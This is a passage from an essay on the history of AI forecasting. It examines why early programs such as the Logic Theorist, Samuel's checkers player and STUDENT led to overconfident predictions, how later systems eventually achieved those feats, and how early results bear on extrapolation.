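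Researchers can choose unrepresentative problems without being dishonest. Lighthill reported that several researchers considered chess and draughts ideal because the games left plenty of scope for ingenuity and required little effort on inessential features. In his debate notes, McCarthy quoted the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's description of chess as the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, and asked whether Lighthill would want to do genetics on elephants. Fruit flies are useful for studying inheritance because they are small and breed quickly, but those same traits make them a poor basis for estimating how long it would take to breed a better elephant.

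McCarthy's defence also depended on researchers using the easy cases to study how a method worked, and he complained that many didn't. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before, then writes a paper pointing out that the computer did it. These papers often gave no coherent account of how the program worked, so readers could not tell which parts might carry over to another task. Rewarding firsts also strengthens the incentive to look for tasks where a first is within reach.

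Sutherland described a subtler kind of selection, in which a person does part of the task before the program starts. He defended robots by arguing that only a machine that takes its input directly from the world will expose this hidden work. He wrote that researchers had not realised how messy most images of real three-dimensional scenes are until they tried to process them. Evans had copied out his figures for ANALOGY by hand as coordinates and assumed that a fairly simple program could have done it. He may have been right for clean printed figures, but such a program could not have handled a photograph of a street.

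### Moravec's case for stronger computers

Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, had a simpler explanation: researchers had underestimated how much computing power they needed. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares the field with early aviation. It argues that an aircraft is extremely difficult to build if the engine is too weak for its weight, as Samuel Langley had found with steam, but "with enough power anything will fly". On this view the early programs were first steps, taken before computers were powerful enough.

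He estimated the shortfall from the human visual system, roughly as follows:

1. The eye processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points. Judging by the thickness of the visual part of the brain, he thought it applied about 1,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image. This makes 10,000 operations on whole images every second.
2. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, would need about 160 seconds for one such operation.
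3. It was therefore about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec took off a factor of ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, which left him with about 100,000 computers to match human vision.

A separate calculation for the entire brain gave a factor of about a million. He expected a million dollars to buy that much power in about ten years.

McCarthy, who worked at the same university, raised doubts in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. He also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute force could solve vision. By Moravec's own figures, a computer could do all the processing for one image in about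 160,000 seconds, or under two days, so if the claim were true, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture right away.

The test works for other programs too. A program that lacks only speed should give the right answer if it runs for long enough. STUDENT would have misread "times" however long it ran. But Moravec also argued that weak computers slow down the people who write the programs, which the test doesn't address. Researchers learn by trying many schemes and comparing the results. If each trial takes two days, 1,000 trials take more than five years, so even a simple solution may go undiscovered for a long time.

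Moravec's earlier timetable was too optimistic. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second). Even supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars then reached only a few million. He now expected cheap machines to reach the target in the 2020s. According to Moravec, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because there were more and more research groups and each bought cheaper machines. When AI programs got faster computers in the 1990s, they started to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles.

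Speech recognition is a good test of Moravec's view because Lighthill had blamed its failures on the combinatorial explosion. He thought programs that learned words from one speaker after another were feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. In 1992, by Moravec's account, a Carnegie Mellon University program called Sphinx II could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker. It had more than 100 times the computing power of a typical AI program of 1970, and it had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. This counts against Lighthill, who had treated a practical difficulty as a much more lasting one. It supports Moravec less clearly, because the method had changed along with the hardware. Moravec himself observed that learning programs work better than hand-written ones once enough computing power is available, so the effects of method and hardware are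 hard to separate.

### Which explanation fits which program

Moravec's explanation was most convincing for seeing and hearing. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea preposterous for sensing. All five early programs worked with symbols that a person had already prepared, so a lack of computing power for sensing cannot be what limited them.

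| Program | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | Combinatorial explosion | Running time rose steeply with each further step in a proof |
| Samuel's checkers player | Weak hardware and missing features | It needed at least 20 times as many stored positions, and its weighted sum stopped improving |
| Gelernter's geometry prover | Selection of the problem | Its diagram removed nearly all false subgoals, and number theory had no equivalent |
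| STUDENT | Missing knowledge | It could not tell that two different phrases meant the same quantity |
| ANALOGY | Selection, and no judgement of relevance | Evans supplied the relations that the puzzles used |

A faster computer would have helped Samuel's checkers program most. Its procedure was already sound, and it would have played better by looking further ahead and storing more positions. But better hardware would not have supplied the features that the masters could not put into words. The Logic Theorist would have proved somewhat longer theorems on a faster machine, but the combinatorial explosion of possible proofs would soon have used up the gain. STUDENT and ANALOGY would have given the same answers sooner.

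### What people could have known in 1960

By 1960 anyone who read the published papers had good reason to doubt that "moderate extrapolation" would be enough. Newell, Shaw and Simon had reported how their running times grew, so readers could estimate the times for harder problems. Samuel had calculated how many more positions his program would need. Wang had found that the logic in *Principia* was much easier for a machine than its reputation suggested, and Bar-Hillel had explained why a translator needs factual knowledge, such as the size of a playpen. It was also known that the researchers had chosen the problems themselves.

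Some of the obstacles were hard to foresee in 1960. Cook did not publish his theorem until 1971, so a fast, general method of proof was still a reasonable hope, at least for the propositional calculus. Few people suspected how much work goes into seeing a cup and picking it up. Michie later explained that people think such tasks are simple because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at them. No one could have known which obstacles would be overcome first, either. A transistor cost about a dollar in 1960 and, by Moravec's figures, a twentieth of a cent in 1976, but by then nobody had found an easy way to give a program the everyday knowledge of a child.

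## How the predicted feats were eventually achieved

Machines eventually did well at every kind of task the early programs had attempted. They took about 40 years to play the games well and prove the first notable new theorem, and about 60 or 70 years to do well at geometry, word problems, visual puzzles and translation.

| Task | First demonstration | Strong human level reached | Years between | Method that succeeded |
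|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1955 | 1994 | 39 | Deep search and a table of solved endings |
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 | 40 | Very fast search with hand-made scoring |
| Theorem proving | 1956 | 1996, for one open problem | 40 | Search through combinations of equations |
| Geometry | 1959 | 2024–25 | 65–66 | Deduction, plus proposals for extra points |
| Algebra word problems | 1964 | About 2023 | About 59 | Language model |
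| Visual analogies | 1964 | 2024 | 60 | Language model trained to reason at length |
| Translation | 1954 | 2025, for some languages | 71 | Language model |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement, and the number of years a feat took is a poor measure of its difficulty. For most of the 39 years before a program won the checkers title, hardly anyone worked on checkers programs. The team behind the winning program had started only five years before the win.

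### Checkers and chess

That team, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta, began work on its program, Chinook, in 1989. Chinook soon earned the right to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. According to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), Tinsley narrowly won in 1992 but withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness. Science News dates Chinook's world title to 1994, though the unfinished match did not settle who was better. By 1996 the program was much stronger than any human player.

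Chinook chose its moves much as Samuel's program had, by searching ahead with alpha-beta pruning and scoring the positions it reached. Samuel's program had learned its scoring weights, but Chinook's makers set theirs by hand. They also gave Chinook a table of endings, computed backward from the end of the game. They worked out the result of every position with one piece, then of every position with two, and so on. A capture always leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result is already in the table.

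To solve the game completely, the team extended the table to ten pieces, or 39 trillion positions, and searched forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached a position in the table. Many lines could be skipped, because one adequate reply is enough to show that a move does not win. The proof therefore needed to cover only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. It showed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Faster machines helped a great deal. The eight-piece table, completed in 1996, took seven years to compute, but the same work took a month in 2001.

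Samuel estimated that exploring the whole game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> moves. But different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and checkers has only about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. By the team's rough estimate, the forward search examined 10<sup>14</sup> of them. Samuel's figure was right for blind search but far higher than a proof would need.

In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Its custom chips examined about 200 million positions a second. It searched forcing lines more deeply than other lines and scored positions on thousands of features that its engineers had chosen with help from grandmasters.

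Newell, Shaw and Simon had cited their own chess program as grounds for confidence, and that program examined only a few moves, each chosen for a purpose. Deep Blue was more like the Los Alamos program of 1956, which examined every move it could. Schaeffer and colleagues recall that imitating people had once seemed the easiest way to achieve strong play, but that human knowledge proved hard to capture. Someone who extrapolated in 1958 from the existing exhaustive programs and faster hardware would have been right about chess, though it took about 40 years. Simon was right that a machine would become champion, but the program he relied on was a poor guide to the method that would succeed.

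### Learning to judge positions

Samuel's learning method outlasted his checkers program. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied a similar method to backgammon, where the dice create so many possibilities that deep search is impractical. His program, TD-Gammon, scored positions with a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. The program learned by playing against itself. After each move, it shifted its score for the previous position toward its score for the new one.

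TD-Gammon learned by a rule close to Samuel's, that a direct score should agree with a later, better-informed one. The main difference was that TD-Gammon corrected its score against the actual result at the end of the game. Samuel had to fix the value of the pieces because his program could otherwise have reached perfect agreement by counting squares. TD-Gammon didn't need this safeguard because it could not alter the result of the game. It came to play nearly as well as the best people. An early version received only the layout of the board and formed its own features, although the strongest versions also used features designed by people.

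AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, combined this kind of learning with search. For each position, its network assigns a probability to every legal move and forecasts the result of the game. The search spends most of its time on the more probable moves and uses the forecasts to evaluate the positions they lead to. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the moves the search ranked highest and its forecasts better match the actual result. The improved network makes the search stronger, which then provides better examples for training.

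AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned to play each better than the strongest programs of the time. In chess it examined about a thousandth as many positions a second as its opponent, Stockfish. It also found its own features, which was what Samuel had most wanted and had still thought remote in 1967.

Of the early demonstrations, Samuel's has the best claim to have been a first step toward the later successes. But more computing power alone would not have been enough. His signature tables had almost stopped improving after 100,000 positions, and the later programs needed a different way of representing what they learned. They also needed far more practice. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate AlphaZero's games.

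### A theorem that nobody had proved

Computers had contributed to important proofs before 1996. In the best known, the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, mathematicians devised the argument and a computer checked the many cases. Simon had predicted that a machine would discover a theorem as well as prove it.

The first well-known case of a program finding the whole proof of an open problem concerned a problem Herbert Robbins posed in 1933. He asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Under two of them, the order and grouping of statements joined by "or" make no difference. In the third, "not-(not-(p or q) or not-(p or not-q))" equals p. Several mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, had tried and failed to settle the question.

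In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof in about eight days. It repeatedly matched one side of an equation with part of another and made the substitution to produce a new equation. It simplified the results, discarded those that were too long or added nothing, and continued until it reached an equation already known to be sufficient. EQP used rules of thumb to limit its search but did not imitate a mathematician's reasoning. In that respect it resembled Wang's programs more than the Logic Theorist. The proof was a list of substitutions, so people and other programs could check every line.

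The computer proof of Robbins's conjecture came 29 years after Simon's deadline and met only half of his prediction, since Robbins had supplied the statement to prove. The problem also suited a machine very well, because it involved a few short equations and required no outside knowledge.

Researchers have since used language models to search for new mathematics. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used one to write short programs, ran and scored them, and kept the best as material for further attempts. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest previously known set had 496. Anyone can verify the new set by checking, for each of its roughly 131,000 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set.

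Some AI results are harder to confirm than others. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program can check each step, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If the proof is in ordinary prose, mathematicians have to read it carefully before it can be considered established, even if the company announcing it believes it is correct.

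### Geometry with extra points

Gelernter's prover has more direct successors. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) illustrate their system's formal language with the same theorem about isosceles triangles that made Gelernter's program famous. They wanted to solve much harder problems, namely all the geometry questions set at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024.

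AlphaGeometry2 combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules until it can derive nothing more. If this doesn't reach the goal, the proof probably needs a point that is not yet in the figure, such as the place where two circles meet. The language model, trained on about 300 million computer-generated theorems, then suggests points to add, and the engine runs again. The model also receives a list of facts that hold numerically in a diagram, a technique that descends from Gelernter's method of checking subgoals.

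The engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry2 solves 42, while gold medallists average 40.9. The system relies heavily on searching through the model's suggestions. Of 26 problems that need extra points in the diagram, the model's single most likely suggestion solved two, and trying 32 suggestions solved nine. Most of the rest required a full tree of suggestions.

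Other results make it less clear how much of this success is due to the language model. On an easier set of 30 Olympiad problems, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, as many as the first AlphaGeometry, and that choosing them by heuristics solved 28. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 27 by combining AlphaGeometry with an older method that turns a figure into algebraic equations. TongGeometry, which Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, solved all 30 using a learned estimate of which lines of search were promising.

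Gelernter's approach therefore achieved much more than his failed forecast about number theory would suggest, once researchers had faster engines and a way to add points. AlphaGeometry2's engine is more than 300 times faster than its predecessor's. But problems still had to be translated into the system's language before the search began. Six of the 50 problems could not be expressed in that language, and an automatic translator handled only 33 of the other 44.

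In early 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues tried two general language models on this test, and neither solved any of the 50 problems. That July, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on an entire Olympiad paper, reading the questions and writing the proofs in ordinary language.

### Word problems, puzzles and translation

Language models accomplished the three remaining tasks. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, adjusting billions of numerical weights whenever a prediction is wrong. They can learn that "the advertisements he runs" and "the notices he puts in the paper" may be the same thing without a programmer telling them, because knowing such connections makes text easier to predict. STUDENT could not work out that these two phrases might match.

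Models also do much better on word problems when they write out their steps, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which they predict the next step. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had solved 92 per cent of a standard set of school word problems this way. A very good pupil might solve them all, so the date in the table is approximate. The method takes almost nothing from STUDENT, which relied on patterns and stored rewordings.

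The nearest modern equivalent of ANALOGY's test is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. There are no answers to choose from, and the rules vary too much for a programmer to list the relevant relations in advance, the way Evans did for ANALOGY.

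General language models did very badly on ARC-AGI until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on a set of unpublished puzzles. OpenAI had used rewards to train o3 to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. The score passed the 85 per cent required for the main prize, but o3 used far more computing than the rules allowed. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public puzzles. o3 received the grids as numbers, so in this test of visual reasoning, as in Evans's, someone had already turned the pictures into symbols. The organisers have since released harder versions of the test.

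Translation took the longest, and its methods changed the most. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began using large collections of translated documents to estimate how words and phrases in one language correspond to those in another. Neural networks later replaced these estimated probabilities, and general language models followed. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) accepts that nobody could write down all the knowledge that Bar-Hillel's "pen" example seemed to require, and proposes learning from large amounts of ordinary writing instead.

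For the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly evaluation in 2025, professional translators marked the errors in translations of texts that the organisers had tried to make difficult. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs evaluated this way. According to the paper's tables, it also matched or beat the human translation in ten of the 15 pairs that had one.

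| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The scores are out of 100. The Maasai row can't show whether machines equalled human translators, because the raters gave even the human translation less than ten points and rarely agreed with one another. The human translators were professionals, but nobody had revised their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require. The comparison is therefore close to Bar-Hillel's own standard, the average qualified translator. By that standard, machines have reached the goal for many language pairs but not all.

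### Feats without general intelligence

By the end of 1997, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion and EQP had proved a theorem that Tarski had tried and failed to prove, but no program could reliably answer ordinary questions about a children's story. Deep Blue could play only chess, Chinook could play only checkers, and EQP could only prove theorems. AlphaZero's method later worked for three games, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each.

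This is strong evidence against the continuum assumption as people applied it to the early programs. If chess and conversation lay on one scale, with chess near the difficult end, a machine that had mastered chess should have been able to converse easily. Simon's prediction about chess came true, but he cared about chess because he expected such skill to extend to the whole range of human abilities, and it did not.

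Unlike the game programs, a single language model can translate a letter, solve a word problem and attempt a puzzle with coloured grids, although its developers didn't write a separate program for any of these tasks. This breadth, whether or not it amounts to general intelligence, came from training on varied text and not from combining the programs that had won at games. The game programs still contributed to language models. Developers use reinforcement learning, of which Samuel's checkers player was an early example, when they reward a model for reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

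### How the critics' forecasts turned out

The seven cases in the table support Bar-Hillel's general thesis about distance. In each, researchers needed only a few years to get a machine to do the task badly or in a small way, and decades more to get one to do it well. These are famous cases in which people had expected faster progress, so the usual gap may be smaller.

His specific forecasts about translation are more mixed. In 1995 Elliott Macklovitch, who worked on tools for translators in Canada, decided to check them. In *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, Macklovitch (1996) estimated that machines had at most five per cent of the world translation market, and thought even this figure generous. Machine translation succeeded mainly in narrow subjects, such as Canadian weather reports, or where readers would accept poor quality. Programs that reasoned about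 the world worked only in toy domains. He concluded that the main obstacle was still, as it had been 35 years earlier, the vast and unpredictable range of knowledge that a translator may need.

On the evidence of 1995, this was a fair verdict. But Bar-Hillel had made several claims, and the next 30 years separated them.

- He wrote in 1962 that the field had reached an impasse and was unlikely to get out of it "without a radical change in the whole approach". This was right, and learning from text was the change.
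- He wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified people, even for scientific texts. This was wrong.
- He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could determine what "pen" meant in his story about the toy box. This was also wrong, since current language models generally choose the playpen.

Bar-Hillel had come close to the method that worked. Macklovitch quotes him as recalling that he had once hoped computers might partly make up for their lack of knowledge by exploiting the redundancy of texts better than human readers do. By 1962 he believed that the limits of such formal methods would "definitely block the way". He seems to have assumed that a machine must either be given its knowledge by a person or do without it. He did not foresee that a machine might learn much of what people know about boxes and pens from what they write.

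Macklovitch had less excuse, because the IBM work had already appeared and he cited it. He thought the work looked radical only at first glance, since its aim was still a machine that translates by itself. To him, a radical change meant leaving the person in charge and giving the machine modest jobs, such as checking that every number in a text also appeared in the translation. Because he was looking for a new aim, he discounted the method that eventually achieved automatic translation.

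Bar-Hillel had also warned in 1962 that "it would be disastrous to extrapolate from these primitive exhibitions of artificial intelligence" to translation. This was sound advice for funders at the time. But the early successes he knew of included not only checkers programs but also perceptrons, which are very simple neural networks. Much larger neural networks now do the translating, so perceptrons were an early form of the approach that eventually worked, although nobody in 1962 had good grounds for singling them out.

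Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could get a machine to draw an inference when a person would, and part of that objection survives in a weaker form. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs that leading systems translate incorrectly. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. The models' training data surely included the fact that men hold men's records, but the models failed to use it here. The collection cannot show how common such errors are, because it includes only examples on which at least eight of ten automatic translations failed.

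His practical recommendation, that a machine and a human editor work together, is also still useful. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), machine translations that people had edited ranked first on average, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked in the middle. An automatic measure produced this ranking, so human judges still need to confirm it.

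Dreyfus's negative forecasts were less accurate. In 1965 he gave digital computers good prospects in checkers, slight ones in chess and Go, and none in ordinary language. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Digital computers also ran AlphaGo when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and they run today's translation systems.

Chess is the most damaging case for Dreyfus, because Deep Blue won by the "counting out" that he had thought inadequate. AlphaZero is also evidence against him, because its network picks out a few promising moves before any search, which serves the function of the "zeroing in" he believed no digital computer could supply. People may zero in by other means, but his forecast holds only if no sequence of definite steps can do the job.

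He was closer to right about language. Explicit rules did not produce a good translator, and the systems that succeeded learned from examples of how people use words. He also ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, since programs succeeded at checkers first, then chess, then Go, and ordinary language later still.

Both critics' predictions were harder to prove wrong than Simon's because they had no deadline. Simon set a deadline of ten years, so anyone could check in 1967 whether he was wrong. A prediction that something will never happen can't be confirmed on any particular date, so in 1995 Macklovitch could have shown at most that nobody had refuted Bar-Hillel yet.

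## What kind of error the first-step fallacy is

The outcome of a forecast does not show whether the reasoning behind it was good. Simon, for instance, was right about the chess championship but wrong about the method. To judge the reasoning itself, it helps to write out the inference the critics attacked:

1. A program has succeeded at a task, such as proving theorems.
2. People need intelligence to do this task.
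3. The task and general intelligence lie on one scale, so the program has covered part of the distance to the goal.
4. Nothing will stop the program's method before the end of the scale.
5. Researchers who carry on with the method will therefore reach the goal.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The early programs showed that machines could do such tasks, and few people denied that the tasks take intelligence in a person. But nobody had shown that there was a single scale, or that the methods would work all the way along it. Someone who commits the first-step fallacy may be making any of three mistakes, each of which calls for a different reply: treating an early success as a guarantee, treating weak evidence as strong, or assuming the single scale without testing it.

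### Guarantees and evidence

Inferring certain success from early success is invalid, and one counterexample is enough to show this. The weighted sum in Samuel's checkers program improved quickly over its first 10,000 book moves, then levelled off far below the masters' standard. But hardly anyone claims that early success guarantees later success. In the 1957 speech that Conversable Economist reprints at length, Simon called his claims "very strong assertions" and said he could not give the detailed evidence for them there. He was claiming to have good evidence, so a critic who shows only that success was not guaranteed has not refuted his forecast.

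An early success can make final success more likely without guaranteeing it. How much more likely depends on how often methods that will never reach the goal also have early successes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase. Imagine 100 research methods, of which 20 can reach general intelligence and 80 will run into a barrier. Before seeing any results, an observer should give each method a 20 per cent chance. Suppose that 18 of the 20 methods that can reach the goal, or 90 per cent, produce an impressive early demonstration.

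- If 60 per cent of the blocked methods also produce one, that adds 48. Of the 66 methods with a demonstration, 18 can reach the goal, so the chance rises only from 20 to 27 per cent.
- If 10 per cent of the blocked methods produce one, that adds 8. Now 18 of 26 can reach the goal, and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

An audience would see the same demonstration in both cases. The cases differ in how well a blocked method would do on the task, which the audience cannot learn from the demonstration. This depends heavily on the choice of task. BASEBALL's task was so restricted that a method with no prospect of handling ordinary English could easily have succeeded. If blocked methods did as well on a task as other methods, the chance would stay at 20 per cent however impressive the program looked.

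Much of the dispute over the Logic Theorist can be restated in these terms. Its makers could reasonably think that finding proofs took something like insight and that a method without it would fail. Wang's program then proved all 52 theorems by fixed rules that required no guessing. Anyone who knew this should have concluded that the task was easy even for methods with no prospects beyond it, and that the Logic Theorist's 38 proofs were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

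Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. In the less favourable example above, a demonstration is 1.5 times as likely if the method can reach the goal as it is if there is a barrier. Five independent demonstrations would raise the chance that the method can reach the goal from 20 to about 65 per cent. But the five best-known early programs were not independent evidence. Although they used several methods, all their tasks had definite goals and a small set of objects that a person had already described in symbols. Once one program had succeeded at such a task, success at another was less surprising, whether or not there was a barrier further on.

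### Whether there is a single scale

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead to overconfident forecasts. The first, the continuum assumption, is that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Mitchell's examples date from long after the 1960s. A magazine recalled that people had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was called a "step toward general intelligence". Like Dreyfus, she thinks people keep overlooking the obstacle of common sense, which includes both everyday knowledge and the ability to use it in new situations.

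"Fallacy" is an odd name for the continuum assumption, because the assumption is a claim about the world and could turn out to be true. Deep Blue's narrowness counts against it only if people's intuitions rank tasks correctly by difficulty. Mitchell lists the belief that they do as her second fallacy, because people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is.

Her third fallacy concerns names. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who labels the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, including himself. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. The General Problem Solver would have been a good program to rename, because its name suggested that it was near the far end of the scale, although a person had to prepare it for every new kind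 of problem.

Feigenbaum helped define progress in 1963 as displacement toward the ultimate goal, but his later description of intelligence makes that definition harder to use. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) calls human intelligence "very multidimensional" and says that AI researchers usually have to study the dimensions separately. Suppose there are ten abilities, each measured from 0 to 10, and the goal is 10 on all of them. A program that starts at 0 on every ability and reaches 10 on one reduces its straight-line distance from the goal from 31.6 to 30, about 5 per cent. This is displacement toward the goal, but further work on the same ability can't reduce the distance any more.

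The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in a forum discussion of Mitchell's paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), that she argues for this part of her case only briefly. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with little, but thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but makes a similar objection using rough numbers. It suggests that a chess program might have 0.001 per cent of general intelligence and GPT-3 one per cent, which would put GPT-3 three orders of magnitude above the chess program and two below 100 per cent.

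GPT-3 could attempt many more kinds of task than Deep Blue. But the percentages depend on the single scale that Mitchell disputes, and nobody measured them. A better reply would be to take a broad sample of the tasks people do and count how many each system can manage. This would measure breadth directly, with general intelligence at the upper end. It would still not show that the same method will work for the remaining tasks. Mitchell leaves open how researchers should measure progress toward general AI.

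### Why early results say little about the ceiling

Even if there is a suitable scale, progress along it may stop before the goal. An exponential curve grows at a rate proportional to its current size. A logistic curve grows at that rate multiplied by 1 − *y*/*L*, where *y* is the current level and *L* is the ceiling. When *y* is tiny compared with *L*, this factor is close to 1, so the two curves grow almost identically. The curves below all start at 1 and at first roughly double with each step.

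| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

If each measurement could be wrong by 10 per cent, nobody could use the first four values to tell the three curves apart. By step 5 the lowest curve is clearly below the other two, which still look the same. By step 10 one of those two is twice as high as the other.

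*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data are good evidence of the growth rate but very weak evidence of the ceiling. More accurate measurements do not always help. If growth is exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling and then starts to slow, even unlimited perfect measurements from the first half give no information about where the ceiling is.

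The same can happen when early data come from an unusual group. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 per cent. They ran two versions with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. The case numbers in the two versions were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Early AI results came from the minority of tasks that best suited the methods, so steady progress on those tasks could have been consistent with very different prospects for the rest.

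### The converse error

It is also a mistake to conclude from a stall that the goal is out of reach. Suppose again that a method has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the goal, and that work on it then stalls for ten years. If half of the methods that eventually succeed stall this long, and 90 per cent of those that never succeed do, the chance falls only to about 12 per cent. The stall would be nearly decisive only if successful methods hardly ever stalled, but they sometimes do, as neural networks did. According to Mitchell, the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems until researchers had far more data, faster chips and better training methods.

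This calculation concerns a single method. The failure of one method is even weaker evidence about whether the goal is possible, because another may succeed. *Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computation, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved that AI is impossible. But the absence of such a proof doesn't make success likely, and a long run of failures can be a reason to doubt it without proving it impossible.

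Dreyfus's record illustrates the difference. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged several of his predictions "astoundingly prescient", including his warning that the optimism of 1965 would fade. They thought he went wrong mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified. They also said he was often right for the right reasons, citing his understanding of ambiguity in language. That judgement is too generous, because Papert had already refuted his argument that digital computers could not overcome ambiguity.

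People who fit S-shaped curves to data often make a numerical version of the converse error. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak as production has continued to rise. A paper published in July 2020 forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021. In both examples the forecasters were right to expect a limit but had little basis for saying how near it was.

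### When extrapolation is reasonable

A forecaster's expertise is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon. In their proposal, the organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language or forming concepts. Armstrong and colleagues argue that any sensible reader at the time would have trusted these experts over an outsider like Dreyfus, but Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth. They also examined 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' dates were about as widely scattered as non-experts'.

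Extrapolation is more reasonable when it meets four conditions, which follow from the weaknesses described above.

- **Many measured steps.** A single success gives no rate of progress, and a few early points fit many different curves.
- **A scale that includes the goal.** Success on school geometry problems cannot by itself show how far a program is from holding a conversation.
- **Problems not chosen to suit the method.** Otherwise a blocked method would probably have succeeded too, and the success is weak evidence.
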